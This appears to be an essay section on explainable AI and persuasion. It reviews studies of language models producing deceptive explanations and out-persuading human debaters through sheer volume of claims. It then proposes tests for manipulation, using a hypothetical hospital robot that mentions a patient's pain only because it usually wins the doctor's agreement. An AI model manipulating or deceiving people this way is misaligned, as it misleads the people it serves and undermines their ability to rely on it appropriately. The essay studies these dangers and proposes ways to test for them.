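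*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of studies in which people classified cases with the help of a program that explained its output. People did better with such programs, but the explanations were "not the decisive driver" of the improvement. The type of explanation made hardly any difference, while the effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) still described the findings of individual studies as inconsistent.

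The analysis means that de Graaf and Malle can't take the benefit for granted, but it doesn't refute them, because sorting cases into categories is very different from finding out why a robot is late. To support their claim, a study would have to compare a robot that gives its reasons with one that gives the same advice without them, and measure how well people judge when to rely on each.

### Explanations for false headlines

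If an explanation can make a right answer more convincing, it can do the same for a wrong one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, with 589 people and 11,780 observations. Participants rated how true a headline was from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false". Others also saw an explanation, which the researchers generated by having the language model GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". An explanation counted as deceptive if it supported the wrong verdict.

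A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or stir stronger emotions. The limits of the rating scale may also contribute, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only 1 point after an honest explanation but down 3 after a deceptive one. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest that deceptive explanations are inherently more persuasive.

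Bad logic made some of the deceptive explanations less effective. An explanation counted as valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. For example, "This lift works whenever its display is lit, and its display is lit" is a valid argument that the lift works, even if the claim about the display is false. "An engineer inspected this lift in May" is invalid, because the lift may have broken down since. For false headlines, people's ratings were 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. This difference roughly cancels what explanations added on average. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

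The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That should help with some false claims, but it won't protect people from valid arguments with false premises. People who scored well on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were not significantly harder to mislead. Those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their knowledge.

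### Persuasion by volume

GPT-3's explanations were short and fixed, but newer models can hold a conversation and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several newer models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

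Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 after helping to choose the topics and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them, they did not improve significantly.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while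 the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

Nobody varied the number of claims on its own, so something else about long, fast replies may have mattered too. But the listeners were bad at judging accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The effect extended to donations in the last experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or a professional canvasser. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

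These effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is less reassuring when someone has to act at once. If the robot persuades a doctor to send a drug by the wrong route, she would change her mind months too late to help the patient.

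Policy proposals can't be marked right or wrong, so Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Their results still give designers a reason to keep explanations short. A doctor can check one claim about the lift, but if she is given thirty-seven, the number alone may convince her.

### Where explaining becomes manipulating

A robot has to fit its explanation to the listener, since nobody wants the whole log. But a robot that knows what a doctor wants to know may also know what will make her agree. Suppose she is about to give the next dose to a porter to deliver, and the robot would rather take it up the ramp itself. Its records show that she nearly always agrees when it mentions a patient's pain, so it tells her, "The patient is in pain, so I should take the medicine up the ramp." The robot still seems to be manipulating her, even though the patient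 is in pain and it has said nothing false about the ramp.

One test is whether the listener could endorse the method if she knew about it. The doctor would probably be annoyed to learn that the robot mentioned pain because this usually gets her to agree, but she would probably be grateful to learn that it left out most of the log because she was in a hurry. The test is useful for choices such as tone, timing and length, which aren't themselves reasons to believe or do anything. It also permits pressure that people ask for, such as when a patient wants the robot to nag him about his exercises.

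However, her answer may depend on how someone describes the method. She might approve of the same program if told that it "mentions what matters most to you". Some people also enjoy flattery and would knowingly endorse it, even when it leads them to bad decisions.

A second test is whether the method works only by giving people good reasons. The robot fails because it appeals to the patient's pain, which is a good reason to hurry but not to choose the ramp over the porter. It would pass if it said, "I can be there in six minutes, and the porter can't leave for another ten."

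Good reasons can fail to make advice more persuasive. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, 663 people considered dilemmas such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, as agreed, or to someone online for $300. A language model advised them to take the selfish option. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation followed only by a summary of the situation. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, pushed people away from that option. The researchers conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something in it looks wrong. They find this worrying in moral matters, where people are supposed to develop their own judgement by weighing reasons.

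The evidence for deference isn't conclusive, because the summary still mentioned the higher price, and some people may have thought about the money again. But if people often defer, the second test can't require good reasons to be what changes the listener's mind, since no speaker could guarantee that. It can only require the speaker to offer good reasons and rely on nothing else. Good reasons can still mislead if the speaker selects them unfairly. For example, the robot could list three real advantages of the ramp and leave out that the porter is free now.

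A third test is whether the system would still use the method if it were wrong. Suppose the porter could leave at once and would get there first. The robot would still mention the patient's pain, because it chose that remark for its effect on the doctor, but it could no longer truthfully say that the porter was busy for ten minutes. "Wrong" here has to mean wrong according to the robot's own evidence, because an honest robot with an out-of-date schedule for the porter would make the same false statement by mistake, without manipulating anyone.

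The third test has a direct connection to appropriate reliance. Let E be the explanation that the doctor hears. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | E) / P(wrong | E) = P(right) / P(wrong) × P(E | right) / P(E | wrong)

If the robot would give the same explanation equally often whether its advice was right or wrong, the last fraction is 1 and she learns nothing from the explanation about whether the advice is right. If the robot is right 70 times in 100, she should still be 70% confident after hearing it. But if the robot gives an explanation in 90% of the cases in which it is right and only 30% of those in which it is wrong, she will hear that explanation in 63 of the 70 right cases and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. After hearing it, she should be 63/72, or about 88%, confident.

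The explanations in two of the experiments fail this test by design. Kim et al. and Danry et al. had a language model argue for both right and wrong answers, and it produced plausible text in either case. Unsurprisingly, these explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, except where the text contained a contradiction or a gap in its logic.

The AI systems that argued about policy also fail the third test, since they would have defended whatever position the researchers assigned. A lawyer or a debater would do the same, but we don't usually call them manipulative for that alone, because everyone knows they have taken a side. The doctor, by contrast, assumes that the robot is telling her what it has found. So the third test applies to speakers who claim to be informing people, and an open advocate can fail it without doing anything wrong.

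This test also allows some manipulation. A robot would pass if it frightened patients into taking their medicine only when the medicine was right for them. It would fail the second test, because the fear would go beyond any reason the robot had given, and most patients would probably not endorse being frightened. A designer therefore needs more than one test. I would start with the third, because engineers can run it without deciding what counts as a good reason. They can change the porter's schedule in a simulation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the robot's explanation changes.

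The doctor can't run this test in the corridor, because she hears only one explanation and can't know what the robot would have said if the porter had been free. The hospital, or whoever approves the robot for use there, would have to run it before she encounters the robot. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems.
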